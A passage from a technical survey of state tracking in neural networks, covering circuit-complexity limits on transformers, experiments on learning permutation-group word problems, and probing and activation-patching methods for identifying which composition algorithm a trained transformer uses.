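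The claim about transformers is also a theorem, assuming a fixed depth, a width polynomial in T and numbers of O(log T) bits. Liu and colleagues outline a proof. An operation on a fixed number of these numbers has only polynomially many possible inputs, so a circuit of fixed depth can store all the answers. Attention also has to add up T values, which threshold circuits can do at a fixed depth. A fixed number of layers therefore gives a circuit of fixed depth. According to Yang and colleagues, the result still holds when the numbers have polynomially many bits.

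Allowing occasional errors does not help either. Any sequence a_1, …, a_T of permutations can be disguised with random permutations u_1, …, u_T by replacing a_1 with a_1u_1, a_2 with u_1⁻¹a_2u_2, and so on. The disguised sequence is completely random, but its product is the original product times u_T. If a network were right on 90% of random sequences, a majority vote over many disguises of any particular sequence would therefore give the right answer, and threshold circuits can compute that vote at a fixed depth.

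### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the remaining belief, that TC0 is smaller than NC1, as of early December 2026. In August, Yang and colleagues called this a 40-year-old open problem. Existing proofs of this kind are still far from settling it. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), strong lower bounds are unknown even for threshold circuits of depth three. For depth two, the best lower bounds on the number of gates stayed below n² for a decade, until Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) passed that mark in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*. On 10 November, Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis (2026), in *Applicative theories can count*, still listed as unknown whether the functions in NC1 differ from those in the counting hierarchy, a class that seems vastly larger.

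The argument against S_5 depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, since Liu and colleagues describe the existence of fixed-depth solutions for non-solvable semiautomata as equivalent to the two classes being equal. AI systems have recently settled other long-standing questions about complexity. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 25 November 2026) discusses proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Neither result separates TC0 from NC1.

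If the classes differ, Liu and colleagues' Theorem 4 shows that no fixed depth works "for sufficiently large T", but it gives no length at which a particular network must fail. A 12-layer transformer can still run a scan over 4,096 permutations of five objects, though the theorem rules out using those 12 layers, with polynomial width, for sequences of every length.

### Four tiers of state tracking

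*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces a benchmark called StateBench and classifies variable assignments into four nested tiers, based on the Krohn-Rhodes decomposition. Each tier allows everything in the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Assignment | Parts the cascade may use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | a constant, set once: `let x = 4` | one-way switches | whether a symbol has occurred yet |
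| Aperiodic | a new constant: `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | flip-flops | flip-flop, corridor |
| Solvable | a change to the variable's own value: `x = x + 5`, modulo a fixed number | flip-flops and counters modulo a prime | parity, S_3, S_4 |
| General | a value from another variable: `x, y = y, x` | flip-flops and any simple groups | A_5, S_5 |

In an r-trivial monoid, a running product that has changed can never return to an earlier value. The flip-flop violates this because "write 0" and "write 1" can alternate forever. In an aperiodic monoid, repeating an element eventually stops having an effect, which is true of writing 0 but not of toggling a light switch. The programming examples are only a rough guide to the last tier, since swaps among four or fewer variables generate a solvable group.

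The tiers correspond to circuit classes. Fixed-depth circuits whose AND and OR gates take any number of inputs can handle the aperiodic tier but not parity. Fixed-depth threshold circuits can handle the solvable tier, but nothing beyond it unless TC0 equals NC1.

The paper proves that one idealized kind of transformer matches this limit exactly. Its attention divides all its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, and its numbers have about log n bits for an input of length n. If TC0 and NC1 differ, such a transformer can solve the word problem for a finite monoid if and only if the monoid is solvable.

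Liu and colleagues' construction covered the solvable tier, but with a different network for each length. Here a single network works for all lengths, so the MLP cannot store a table of remainders that grows with the input. Instead, for a counter modulo a prime p, separate attention heads count how often each value from 0 to p − 1 has occurred. No count can exceed the current position, as Merrill and Sabharwal's seven-layer method for division with remainder requires. An MLP then combines the remainders. Each such counter takes eight layers in all and a flip-flop takes one, so S_3 takes 16 layers and S_4 takes 32.

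### How precision changes the answer

Both one-layer constructions depend on small differences. After 1,000 bits, one more 1 changes the average by 0.001, and a network needs about ten bits of precision to detect that. The flip-flop construction must also distinguish a score of j/T from one of (j + 1)/T. A fixed-size number format eventually rounds such differences away, but about log n bits are enough to preserve them.

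*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* collects the known results for a single network that must work at every length. "Softmax" means ordinary attention.

| Precision | Attention | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of bits | Softmax | r-trivial; also some aperiodic ones under certain rounding rules |
| Fixed, except while attention adds up its inputs | Softmax | some aperiodic ones, but not all |
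| About log n bits | Softmax | at most the solvable ones, if TC0 ≠ NC1; exact range unknown |
| About log n bits | Equal weight on the highest scores | exactly the solvable ones, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

(The result in the second row comes from C-RASP, a small programming language that models transformers.)

The same architecture can therefore belong to the lowest tier or perhaps the third, depending on how it stores numbers. Real networks use formats of fixed size, but the fixed-precision limits of the lowest tier need not apply to them at practical lengths, because numbering the positions in a context of a million tokens takes only 20 bits, fewer than a 32-bit format offers. The results for logarithmic precision don't describe real networks perfectly either, because they rely on idealized attention or on weights chosen for one length.

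## Whether training finds these solutions, and how much data it takes

A single layer with hand-picked weights can compute the parity of a 100-bit string. When Liu and colleagues trained 20 six-layer transformers to do it, the best run got 99.5% of the states right and the median run got 85.2%. Training can therefore come close to a solution, but a typical run did not. One good run out of 20 doesn't show whether training can find suitable weights regularly, from an amount of data that anyone could supply.

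### Nineteen automata at length 100

Liu and colleagues chose 19 semiautomata, including counters, corridors, a language of nested brackets and several permutation groups. For each one, they trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers to output the state at every position of random sequences of length 100. They drew new sequences for every batch, and each run used at most a million of the more than 10^30 possible sequences, so a model could not solve the task by memorizing them.

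For each of the 19, the best of 20 runs passed 99% at some depth. The table gives the percentage of correct states for six of them, with the best run first and the median second.

| | 2 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of nine places | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 / 83.0 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 86.4 | 100 / 99.3 |
| S_3 | 27.2 / 26.8 | 100 / 99.6 | 100 / 96.2 | 100 / 99.3 |
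| A_5 | 23.1 / 18.7 | 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| S_4 | 17.6 / 15.1 | 72.5 / 43.6 | 98.7 / 88.1 | 99.9 / 97.8 |
| S_5 | 11.8 / 11.0 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 97.2 / 91.3 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

Non-commutative groups needed deeper networks, as the constructions suggest. But the depth needed in training is an imperfect measure of a group's difficulty. A_5 took seven layers to reach 100%, while A_4, a solvable group contained in it, took ten to pass 99%, which still means about one wrong state per sequence. Liu and colleagues point out that the larger group's labels carry more information. Seven layers is less than half of what Merrill and Sabharwal's fit gives for A_5 at this length, perhaps because these sequences used only three different permutations as inputs.

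Training was unstable, with accuracy differing widely between runs that started from different random weights and sometimes falling as a run went on. More layers did not always help. On a combination of three parity counters, the best run reached 100% accuracy with five layers but only 80.6% with 16. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped on some groups but hurt on the brackets and the corridor.

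Liu and colleagues also examined attention patterns in networks trained on the corridor task. In the first layer of a four-layer network, a head spread its attention evenly over all earlier moves, as a running sum requires. In the last layer, some heads concentrated on the latest visit to the left wall and others on the latest visit to the right wall. These patterns correspond to the two steps of the gridworld construction. However, Liu and colleagues do not claim that the networks implement their constructions, and they could interpret only a few simple models. They also did not try to distinguish fixed-depth solutions from scans. An attention pattern shows which positions a network reads from, but not what it computes from them.

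All these runs had a label at every position. Another experiment included each label only with a certain probability. As labels became rarer, the transformer kept its accuracy on parity but lost much of it on S_5. An LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control what its hidden vector keeps, stayed perfect on both. Hiding part of every label reduced accuracy far less than hiding most labels entirely. When each label gave the place of only one object, the best of 25 transformers still reached 99.6% on sequences of 40 permutations from S_5.

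### How many sequences a network needs

Because Liu and colleagues drew new data for every batch, their results don't show how little data would have been enough. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the minimal sample size N*, the smallest number of training sequences for which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates with five random seeds each) reaches a loss of at most 10^−4 on new sequences. They searched training sets of up to 16 million sequences to find N*, and the whole study took more than 200,000 training runs. The test sequences follow the same length distribution as the training sequences, so longer inputs can't explain a failure. Because only one of the 15 runs has to succeed, N* may understate how much data a typical run needs.

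Their main task is addition modulo m, with m from 2 to 100 and maximum sequence lengths from 5 to 30. They compare a six-layer transformer with a one-layer LSTM and a Dense-SSM, a recurrent network that multiplies its hidden vector by a matrix determined by the current input. The table gives N* for sequences of mixed lengths from 2 to 20, under the three kinds of supervision described earlier. "Failed" means no run succeeded even on the largest training set.

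| | Parity, final answer only | Parity, label at every position | Parity, chain of thought | Modulo 5, label at every position | Modulo 5, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | failed | 2,000 | 744 | 2,000,000 | 1,700 |
| LSTM | 64 | 2 | 13,400 | 80 | 68,100 |
| Dense-SSM | 38 | 2 | failed | 10 | failed |

When trained only on final answers, the transformer learned parity up to length 10 but not up to length 20. For addition modulo 5, it needed more than a thousand times as much data with labels at every position as with chain of thought. The recurrent networks did better with labels at every position than with chain of thought, which would require them to hold the whole input in a single hidden vector before writing out the running totals.

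Two sequences are very few, but parity has only four combinations of state and input, and a network that applies one rule at every step has little else to learn. Addition modulo m has m² combinations. When Ebrahimi and colleagues supplied the shortest sequences first, using every sequence of one length before moving to the next, the Dense-SSM with labels at every position needed close to m² sequences: about 25 for m = 5, 225 for m = 15 and 2,500 for m = 50.

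Under the same schedule, the transformer with chain of thought needed slightly more training sequences than there are sequences shorter than the maximum length. For addition modulo 20 with lengths up to 5, there are 20² + 20³ + 20⁴ = 168,400 shorter sequences, and it needed 168,600. Modulo 50, there are about 6.38 million, and it needed 6.4 million. So it seems to have succeeded only soon after the first sequences of length 5 arrived, without generalizing to that length from its training on length 4.

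*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on S_3 fitted its training sequences but got new ones wrong. Liu and colleagues' transformers learned the same group almost perfectly when trained on a constant supply of new sequences.

### Sharing between lengths

To measure how much the data for one length helps with another, Ebrahimi and colleagues define a sharing factor

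κ = (N*_2 + N*_3 + … + N*_L) / N*_joint.

The numerator is the total data that separate networks need when each learns one length from 2 to L. The denominator is the data that one network needs to learn all these lengths together. If κ is well above 1, learning one length reduces the data needed for the others. A value near 1 suggests a separate solution for each length, and a value below 1 means that learning some lengths interferes with learning others.

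For addition modulo 5, the LSTM and the Dense-SSM had κ values far above 1 when trained either on final answers or on labels at every position. The transformer's κ stayed near or below 1 in every format. With chain of thought it was 0.28, so joint training took about 3.6 times as much data as all the separate networks combined. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the same pattern on S_5 and in transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia. Networks with a high κ were also the ones that stayed correct on longer inputs.

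They conclude that transformers learn separate mechanisms for separate lengths, but some of the low values may have another cause. With chain of thought, the number the network needs for its next running total lies a fixed distance back, set by the length of the input. When every input has length 10, the network can always copy from the same distance, and it learns addition modulo 5 from about 30 sequences. When lengths range from 2 to 10, the distance varies, and it needs 1,100. So part of the interference may come from finding the right input rather than from updating the state.

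With labels at every position, a transformer that gets every position right in a sequence of 20 numbers has also solved every shorter length, because causal attention uses only the current and earlier positions. Learning addition modulo 5 took 9,200 sequences when all had length 20 and two million when lengths ranged from 2 to 20. Only one in 19 of the mixed sequences reaches position 20, so a shortage of late labels could explain a roughly 19-fold increase in the number of sequences needed. The actual increase was more than 200-fold, and interference between lengths could explain the rest.

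### Whether the lack of a recurrent state is the cause

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the contrast to an "induction bias", named after the induction step in a mathematical proof. A recurrent network has to apply each update to its state as it arrives, so it tends to learn a rule that it can reuse at every step, and therefore on sequences of any length.

Their own results show that having a recurrent state is not enough. Mamba, a widely used state-space model, is recurrent, but its κ was only slightly better than the transformer's with final answers or with labels at every position, and it was poor with chain of thought. Even the LSTM's κ dropped to about 1 with chain of thought. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* also notes that the most popular form of recurrence cannot track state. Recurrence seems to help when its update can represent the transition and the labels arrive when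 the update happens.

The lack of a recurrent state does not by itself make a network learn each length separately. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), two-layer transformers learned to copy the token three places back on inputs of up to 16 tokens. With rotary encodings, which represent the distance between two positions, the network still copied perfectly at length 48. With a learned vector for each absolute position, accuracy fell to 37%. Copying is not state tracking, and the Llama and Pythia variants also used rotary encodings without sharing more between lengths. But *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that rotary transformers stayed accurate to roughly ten times their training length on simple memory tasks. The induction bias is therefore a tendency that depends on the task.

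### The cost of composing everything at once

A network can also reuse a rule without recurrence, by applying the same operation to neighbouring pairs. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) work out how much harder it is to compose group elements without such reuse. They study a two-layer feedforward network, with no attention, that reads k group elements at once and has to output their product.

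Their analysis uses irreducible representations, the smallest systems of matrices that multiply in the same way as the group's elements. Apart from the trivial one, S_3 has two. One assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, and the other uses 2×2 matrices. The two-layer network can represent the task exactly with a width of

(k + 1) · 2^k · Σ n^(k+1),

where the sum runs over the sizes n of the non-trivial representations, counting complex-conjugate pairs once. For ten elements, this gives 33,792 units for addition modulo 6 and about 23 million for S_3, though both groups have six elements. The formula gives a sufficient width, but Marchetti and colleagues prove that exponential growth in k is unavoidable in general. In 2,205 training runs on counters, the width that networks needed grew in line with the theory.

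In their analysis, a network that starts from very small weights learns one representation at a time. When each element is encoded in the usual way, as a single 1 among 0s, the network learns smaller representations first, and this ordering is more pronounced for longer sequences. In S_3, the network therefore learns the parity of the permutation before the rest of the state.

Networks that use associativity do not need exponential width. A recurrent network can compose k elements in k steps with a width of order |G|^(3/2) regardless of k, where |G| is the number of elements in the group. A multilayer network can use the same width for each pair and finish in log₂ k layers. Marchetti and colleagues construct the weights for both networks but do not prove that training finds them. Their trained recurrent networks did show some of the expected structure. The exponential bound also doesn't apply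 to shallow transformers, as the one-layer construction for parity shows.

### A limit of transformers or of their training

Transformers can learn to track state at these lengths, since Liu and colleagues' networks tracked S_5 through 100 updates. But these results do show that state tracking is harder to learn for ordinary transformers than for suitable recurrent networks, and that the training set-up determines how much harder. The gap also appears in larger networks. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, transformers with 275 million parameters did not fully learn the hardest tier even at their training lengths, while recurrent networks of the same size did. Ordering the data so that sequences with fewer decisive steps came first helped only one kind of transformer, and only slightly.

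Some of the difficulty would affect any architecture. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which k given permutations of N objects alternate with k hidden ones that the network has to learn. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the solution. But if all training examples have the full length k, any method that learns from approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does, needs data or computation that grows exponentially with k. This bound also applies to recurrent networks. With no limit on computation, about kN log N examples would be enough.

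Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn the task from a polynomial number of examples if the training data also include shorter compositions, of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, either in order of length or mixed together. The proof is for a simplified transformer with some weights fixed in advance. In an experiment with a standard transformer, training on compositions of length 4 alone failed, but training on 100,000 examples of lengths 1, 2 and 4 succeeded.

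Mixing lengths did not help Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformers in the same way, so the easier examples have to suit the network as well as the task. Their recurrent networks also had an advantage, because a word problem uses the same rule at every step. This repetition is built into a recurrent network, but a transformer has to learn it from the data. The recurrent networks would lose that advantage on Wang and colleagues' task, where each step has its own hidden permutation and a rule learned at one step is of no use at the next.

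## How to tell step-by-step from parallel computation inside a network

Two transformers can give the same answers but compute them differently. If a 12-layer network gets all 100 running products right, it can't be applying just one update per layer, because that would let it finish only the first 13. To identify the method it does use, researchers examine the vectors inside the network or compare networks of different depths. Li and colleagues describe four algorithms that a transformer could use to compose permutations, and derive what each would look like under two kinds of measurement.

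### Four candidate algorithms

Let a_t be the update at position t, s_t = a_1 ⋯ a_t the running product, and h_{t,l} the value at position t after layer l. All four algorithms start with h_{t,0} = a_t, so h_{1,0} already equals s_1.

The sequential algorithm composes one permutation per layer, from left to right. In layer l, position l + 1 fetches s_l from its neighbour and multiplies it by its own update. After layer l, position t holds s_t if t ≤ l + 1, and otherwise still holds its update, a_t. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* argues more generally that a network's depth limits how many updates it can follow with any method in which each state depends on the previous state and the current input.

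The parallel algorithm finishes every running product at a fixed layer p, however long the sequence is. Before layer p, position t holds its own update and perhaps some intermediate counts, and from layer p onward it holds s_t. The method that tracks S_3 with two counters works this way.

The associative algorithm is a parallel scan. After layer l, position t holds the product of the last 2^l updates. If t ≤ 2^l, that product includes every update so far and equals the state s_t.

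The parity-associative algorithm stores two values at each position: the parity of s_t and a "complement", which is the other information needed to identify the product. A fixed number of layers can compute the parity for all positions at once, while a scan computes the complement. In S_3, the complement could be the number of steps (0, 1 or 2) in the rotation. Once the parities have been computed, position t holds the parity of all t updates but the complement of only the last 2^l updates. Li and colleagues know of no earlier proposal for this algorithm, and they leave open how a network would compose the complements.

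### What a probe should find

For each possible answer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, and it picks the answer with the highest sum. Li and colleagues freeze the network. At each layer, they fit one probe to predict s_t and another to predict its parity, then test both on new sequences.

By definition, the share of positions with a readable state at layer l is (l + 1)/T for the sequential algorithm, which Li and colleagues round to l/T, and 2^l/T for the scan. For the parallel algorithm, it jumps to 1 at layer p. The table gives the number of readable states for T = 16, assuming that the parallel algorithm finishes at layer 2 and that the parity-associative algorithm has its parities after layer 1.

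| After layer | Sequential | Parallel | Associative | Parity-associative | Parity-associative, parity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

At the other positions, the probe can do no better than chance. If the updates are uniformly random, the product of the last few contains no information about s_t, because the missing earlier part is equally likely to be any permutation. Chance accuracy in S_3 is 1/6, so after layer 2 of the scan a probe should be right in 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/6 = 3/8 of cases. With the parity available, chance accuracy rises to 1/3, so the parity-associative algorithm should give 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. The parity probe distinguishes the two algorithms more clearly, because under the scan its curve rises no faster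 than the state probe's.

### What patching should find

Activation patching tests whether the output depends on a vector. Li and colleagues take a clean input, with answer ŷ, and a corrupted input that differs only in its first permutation, with answer ŷ′. They run the network on the corrupted input, but after layer l they overwrite the vectors at positions 1 to t with those from the clean run. This is prefix patching. They measure its effect on the final answer by the normalized logit difference,

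NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted), where LD = log p(ŷ) − log p(ŷ′).

It is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the clean result.

For example, the eight updates of the earlier scan have the product 312. Changing the first from 213 to 321 changes the product to 231. After layer 2 of the scan, position 4 holds 213 in the clean run and 321 in the corrupted run, while position 8 holds 132 in both. Patching positions 1 to 3 doesn't change the answer, because position 8 next fetches the value at position 4 and computes 321 · 132 = 231. Patching positions 1 to 4 gives 213 · 132 = 312, so the NLD rises from 0 to 1. Under the sequential algorithm, patching positions 1 to 3 would be enough, because position 4 next fetches the running product from position 3.

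The next table gives the shortest prefix that restores the clean answer for T = 16, under the same assumptions as before. For the parity-associative algorithm, this prefix depends on whether the corrupted permutation has the same parity as the original.

| After layer | Sequential | Parallel | Associative | Parity-associative, same parity | Parity-associative, opposite parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
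| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

(The parallel column is for a corruption that keeps the parity. If the parity changes, the two-counter method already has a wrong value at every position after layer 1, and the jump to 16 comes one layer earlier.)

When the two inputs in a pair have opposite parities, the last position of a parity-associative network keeps the corrupted parity until the patch reaches that position. A patch that covers the complement but not the last position therefore restores the answer only for pairs with the same parity. Li and colleagues expect restoration, averaged over both kinds of pair, to be about 50% in a region between those with no restoration and full restoration. The exact figure depends on the group; in S_3, only two of the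 five possible replacements for a permutation share its parity.

A single pair can also produce an NLD of one half. If the first update in the example becomes 123, the corrupted answer is 132. Patching positions 1 to 4 after layer 2 would then combine the clean complement (two steps) with the corrupted parity (odd). This gives 321, which is neither the clean nor the corrupted answer. If the network gives the clean and corrupted answers about the same small probability, LD is near zero and the NLD is near one half, even though the patch has not restored the right answer.

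The regular doubling in the associative column also depends on 16 being a power of two. For 100 updates, the length Li and colleagues use, the same scan gives prefixes of 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 36 and 100 after layers 0 to 7, because 100 = 64 + 32 + 4. A smooth exponential curve at that length would suggest something like a scan, but not exactly this one.

### Depth as a separate test

To measure depth scaling, researchers train networks of several depths and record the longest sequence each one solves, which requires no access to the internal vectors. With d layers, the sequential algorithm handles d + 1 updates, and a scan with one layer per round handles 2^d. The parallel algorithm fails with fewer than p layers. With p or more, it handles any length that its width and precision allow. A parity-associative network and a scan produce the same curve unless researchers score parity separately.

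Merrill and colleagues used three groups of 60 elements each, so that differences would come from the multiplication rule and not from the number of possible answers. The groups were A_5, addition modulo 60, and A_4 × Z_5, which pairs an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5 and is solvable but not commutative. They counted a depth as sufficient if a model of that depth exceeded 90% accuracy on full sequences. The training data always included all 3,600 sequences of length 2.

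Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on A_5, as the theory suggests, but also on A_4 × Z_5, which has a fixed-depth solution in threshold circuits. At any given depth, they did at least as well on A_4 × Z_5 as on A_5. Merrill and colleagues suggest that transformers may be unable to express the fixed-depth solution, or may be able to express it but have trouble learning it. The later proof that idealized transformers can solve the word problem for every solvable monoid favours the second explanation, though the question remains open for ordinary attention. Either way, needing more layers for longer sequences does not show that a task has no fixed-depth solution.

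Merrill and Sabharwal measured more precisely how the number of A_5 updates a transformer can track grows with depth, using transformers of width 512 trained on 100 million sequences. Their fitted line, d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n the number of updates, has an r² of 0.93. It gives about 23 updates for 6 layers and 313 for 24. A network that handled a fixed number of updates per layer would reach only about 92 with 24 layers, so the result is evidence against the sequential algorithm even if each layer applies several updates.

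A second series of runs suggests that the gain does not come merely from having more weights. With six layers and widths w from 128 to 1,024, the fit was n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, with an r² of 0.98. Doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 adds only about seven updates, even though it roughly quadruples the number of weights, as going from 6 to 24 layers does.

The exact form of the depth curve is less certain. Merrill and Sabharwal kept only the best run at each depth, choosing from eight runs at 24 layers but only three at some other depths. Their line gives 55 updates for 12 layers, while a power law through its two ends, with n growing roughly as d^1.9, would give about 85. They report no comparison between the two kinds of curve. They also trained on sequences of length 2, then 4, and so on, because training directly on long sequences failed. This training order may itself favour methods that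 double the length.

Heo and colleagues repeated the test on A_5 with 1 to 8 layers and a threshold of 90% on training sequences. Their transformers followed the trend of a bound that allows one doubling per layer, much faster than one doubling per 4.8 layers. State-space models stopped improving at four or five layers, and one type reached length 35 with five layers and only 36 with eight. Heo and colleagues have no firm explanation for this, but they describe the deeper models as hard to train, and their plot omits deep models that did no better than shallower ones. A depth curve therefore depends on which solutions training finds, as well as on what each depth allows.

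### Where the signatures can mislead

Li and colleagues describe their signatures as necessary but not sufficient. A linear probe can miss information that a network has. Suppose a network places the six states of S_3 at the corners of a regular hexagon, with even and odd states alternating. A linear probe can identify every state, but no straight line puts more than four of the six on the correct side for parity. In some of Li and colleagues' scan-type networks, a linear probe can read the state from the final-layer vectors but not its parity. A more powerful probe can seem to find information that the network has not yet computed. For example, if a position holds the number of odd permutations so far, a nonlinear probe could work out the parity from that number.

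One way around this is to use no trained probe. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies transformers with a repeated block that follow a permutation from node to node. Besides training linear probes, it stops the repetition early and applies the network's own output layer to the resulting vectors. This "logit lens" shows what the network would have output at that point.

A probe can correctly decode information that the network does not use in its answer. After layer 2 of a 16-update scan, for example, a probe can read the running products at positions 1 to 4, but the final answer uses only the one at position 4. Deleting vectors one at a time shows which ones the answer depends on. After layer 2, these are the vectors at 14 positions under the sequential algorithm (3 to 16), four under the scan (4, 8, 12 and 16) and only the last under the parallel algorithm. Li and colleagues ran such a test by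 overwriting single vectors with zeros. But a network may never produce a vector of zeros in normal use, so later layers could fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

Patching has a similar weakness because the result depends on the choice of corrupted input. If the clean and corrupted inputs always have the same parity, the scan and the parity-associative algorithm give identical patterns. If they always have opposite parities, the parity-associative algorithm looks like the parallel one. Researchers should therefore test both kinds of pair and plot them separately. Changing a later update also helps distinguish the scan from the sequential algorithm. If the ninth of 16 updates differs, restoring the answer after layer 2 requires patching the first 12 positions under the scan but only the first nine under the sequential algorithm.

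Patching a full vector may also transfer features other than the value of interest, so its effect is not specific evidence for any one feature. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* notes this limitation when it reports patching between 6,144 pairs of inputs with one controlled difference. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), another study of transformers with a repeated block, raises the same concern but uses a stricter test. It moves a state e from one run into another that is about to apply an operation r, and checks whether the next state is r(e). Producing a new answer that the hypothesis predicted is stronger evidence than recovering a known clean answer. *Inside the Loop* instead patches from two different sources, one with the same permutation but a different starting node, and one with the same starting node but a different permutation. This can help distinguish a stored node from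 a stored map.

Even with these precautions, some algorithms can't be told apart. For short sequences, a network could store uncombined lists of recent updates and multiply them out only once an earlier running product is available. At position 16, for example, it would read s_8 in layer 4 and apply the last eight updates using a very large lookup table. The running products would appear at the same layers as in the scan, and prefix patching would give the same boundaries.

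To tell whether a network runs a scan or keeps a list of updates, researchers could probe late positions for the product of a stretch of updates instead of the running product. After layer 2 of a scan, position 16 should hold the product of updates 13 to 16 in a readable form, though s_16 is not yet available. Researchers could then edit only the part of the vector that the probe reads, changing the stored product from u to v. If the network runs a scan, its final answer should change from s_12 u to s_12 v. If it keeps a list, the edit should have little effect because the four updates should still determine the answer.

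## The two algorithms found in transformers trained on permutations

Li and colleagues applied both kinds of measurement to transformers trained on S_3 and S_5, and also examined the models' attention, internal geometry and accuracy at different lengths. Some of the models matched the associative scan and the others matched the parity-associative algorithm. None matched the sequential or the parallel algorithm.

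For each of S_3 and S_5, Li and colleagues used a million different sequences of 100 permutations, 90% for training and 10% for analysis. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model pretrained on the Pile, a large text collection. They trained it further with a label at every position for 20 passes through the data, or about 140,000 steps. They also trained other sizes of Pythia and several sizes of GPT-2, from both pretrained and random weights, with up to 12 orderings of the data. Two runs that differed only in the ordering could end up in different groups.

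Unsurprisingly, these networks did not learn the sequential algorithm, since twelve layers are too few for it at this length. It is more surprising that they did not learn the parallel algorithm, at least for S_3, because they had enough capacity for the two-counter method.

### Patching and probes

In prefix patching, the opening stretch of the sequence that no longer affected the answer grew roughly exponentially with depth for both groups, as it would in a scan.

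Li and colleagues distinguished the two groups of networks by plotting input pairs according to whether their clean and corrupted answers had the same parity. In scan-type networks, the boundary was the same for both kinds of pair. In parity-associative networks, pairs with the same parity gave the same curve as the scan, but pairs with opposite parities gave a pattern close to the parallel algorithm's. From around layers 3 to 5 onward, the last position held the parity, and a patch that left this position unchanged produced answers of the wrong parity. The results varied little across 200 pairs of S_3 inputs.

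Zeroing single vectors had similar effects for both groups. In the early layers, zeroing the vector at almost any position made the answer worse. In deeper layers, the positions that mattered were increasingly far apart, as expected if each one holds the product of a longer stretch of permutations.

The probing results matched the patching results in every network. The share of positions at which a linear probe could decode the state grew roughly exponentially with depth. Probes could decode the parity from early layers on in parity-associative networks, but only at the last layer or not at all in scan-type networks. Li and colleagues also trained probes to predict the final state of S_3 sequences of 5 to 100 permutations. At about layer 2 of a parity-associative network, these probes gave the correct state a probability of about 1/3, which is what knowing only the parity would allow.

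### From three candidates to one

In the scan example, six of the eight permutations are odd, so the product is even and must be 123, 231 or 312. These put object A in place 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the second stage only has to find A's place to identify the state.

Suppose that for each stretch of updates the network stores only where an object starting in place 1 would end up. After two rounds of the scan, position 4 holds the value 2, because the first four updates have the product 213. Position 8 holds the value 1, because the last four have the product 132. Object A is therefore in place 2 after four updates, but the value at position 8 applies only to an object starting in place 1. Both 123 and 132 would produce that value, but 123 would leave A in place 2 and 132 would move it to place 3.

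The stored parities determine which is correct. The running product is odd at position 4 and even at position 8, so the product of the four updates at positions 5 to 8 is odd and must be 132. Object A ends in place 3, so the final state is 312, the only even state with A in that place.

This is only one possible rule for the second stage, and the trained networks seem to have represented the complement differently from run to run. Whatever the rule, if a network finds the complement with a scan, knowing the parity doesn't reduce the number of rounds. Under the rule in this example, a wrong parity would also make the complement wrong.

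In the S_3 networks, the vectors for the six states formed a triangular prism near the last layer. One direction separated the even states from the odd ones, and each edge between the two triangles joined an even state to an odd state with the same complement. Li and colleagues found this shape in all the parity-associative networks they examined, but the pairing of the states differed. One possible pairing joins 123 to 213, 312 to 132, and 231 to 321. The states in each pair have the same third digit, so the complement is the place of object C.

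The three even states can be paired with the three odd ones in six ways. Three of these pairings correspond to where a particular object is, and the other three to which object is in a particular place. The networks may therefore have found equally good descriptions of the same information.

For S_5, parity again had its own direction, but the two other directions that Li and colleagues plotted showed four clusters. The position of the digit 1 in the state's five-digit string determined the cluster, with two of the five positions sharing one. Knowing the parity and cluster narrows the 120 possible states to 12 or 24, so the network must have stored the remaining information about the state in other directions.

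### Parity heads and attention trees

The parity-associative networks also had attention heads that attended more to odd permutations. Li and colleagues measured this with a parity head score, the percentage of sequence lengths at which a head attends significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. They used lengths from 5 to 80 for S_3 and from 5 to 50 for S_5. The table gives the three highest scores in one network of each type.

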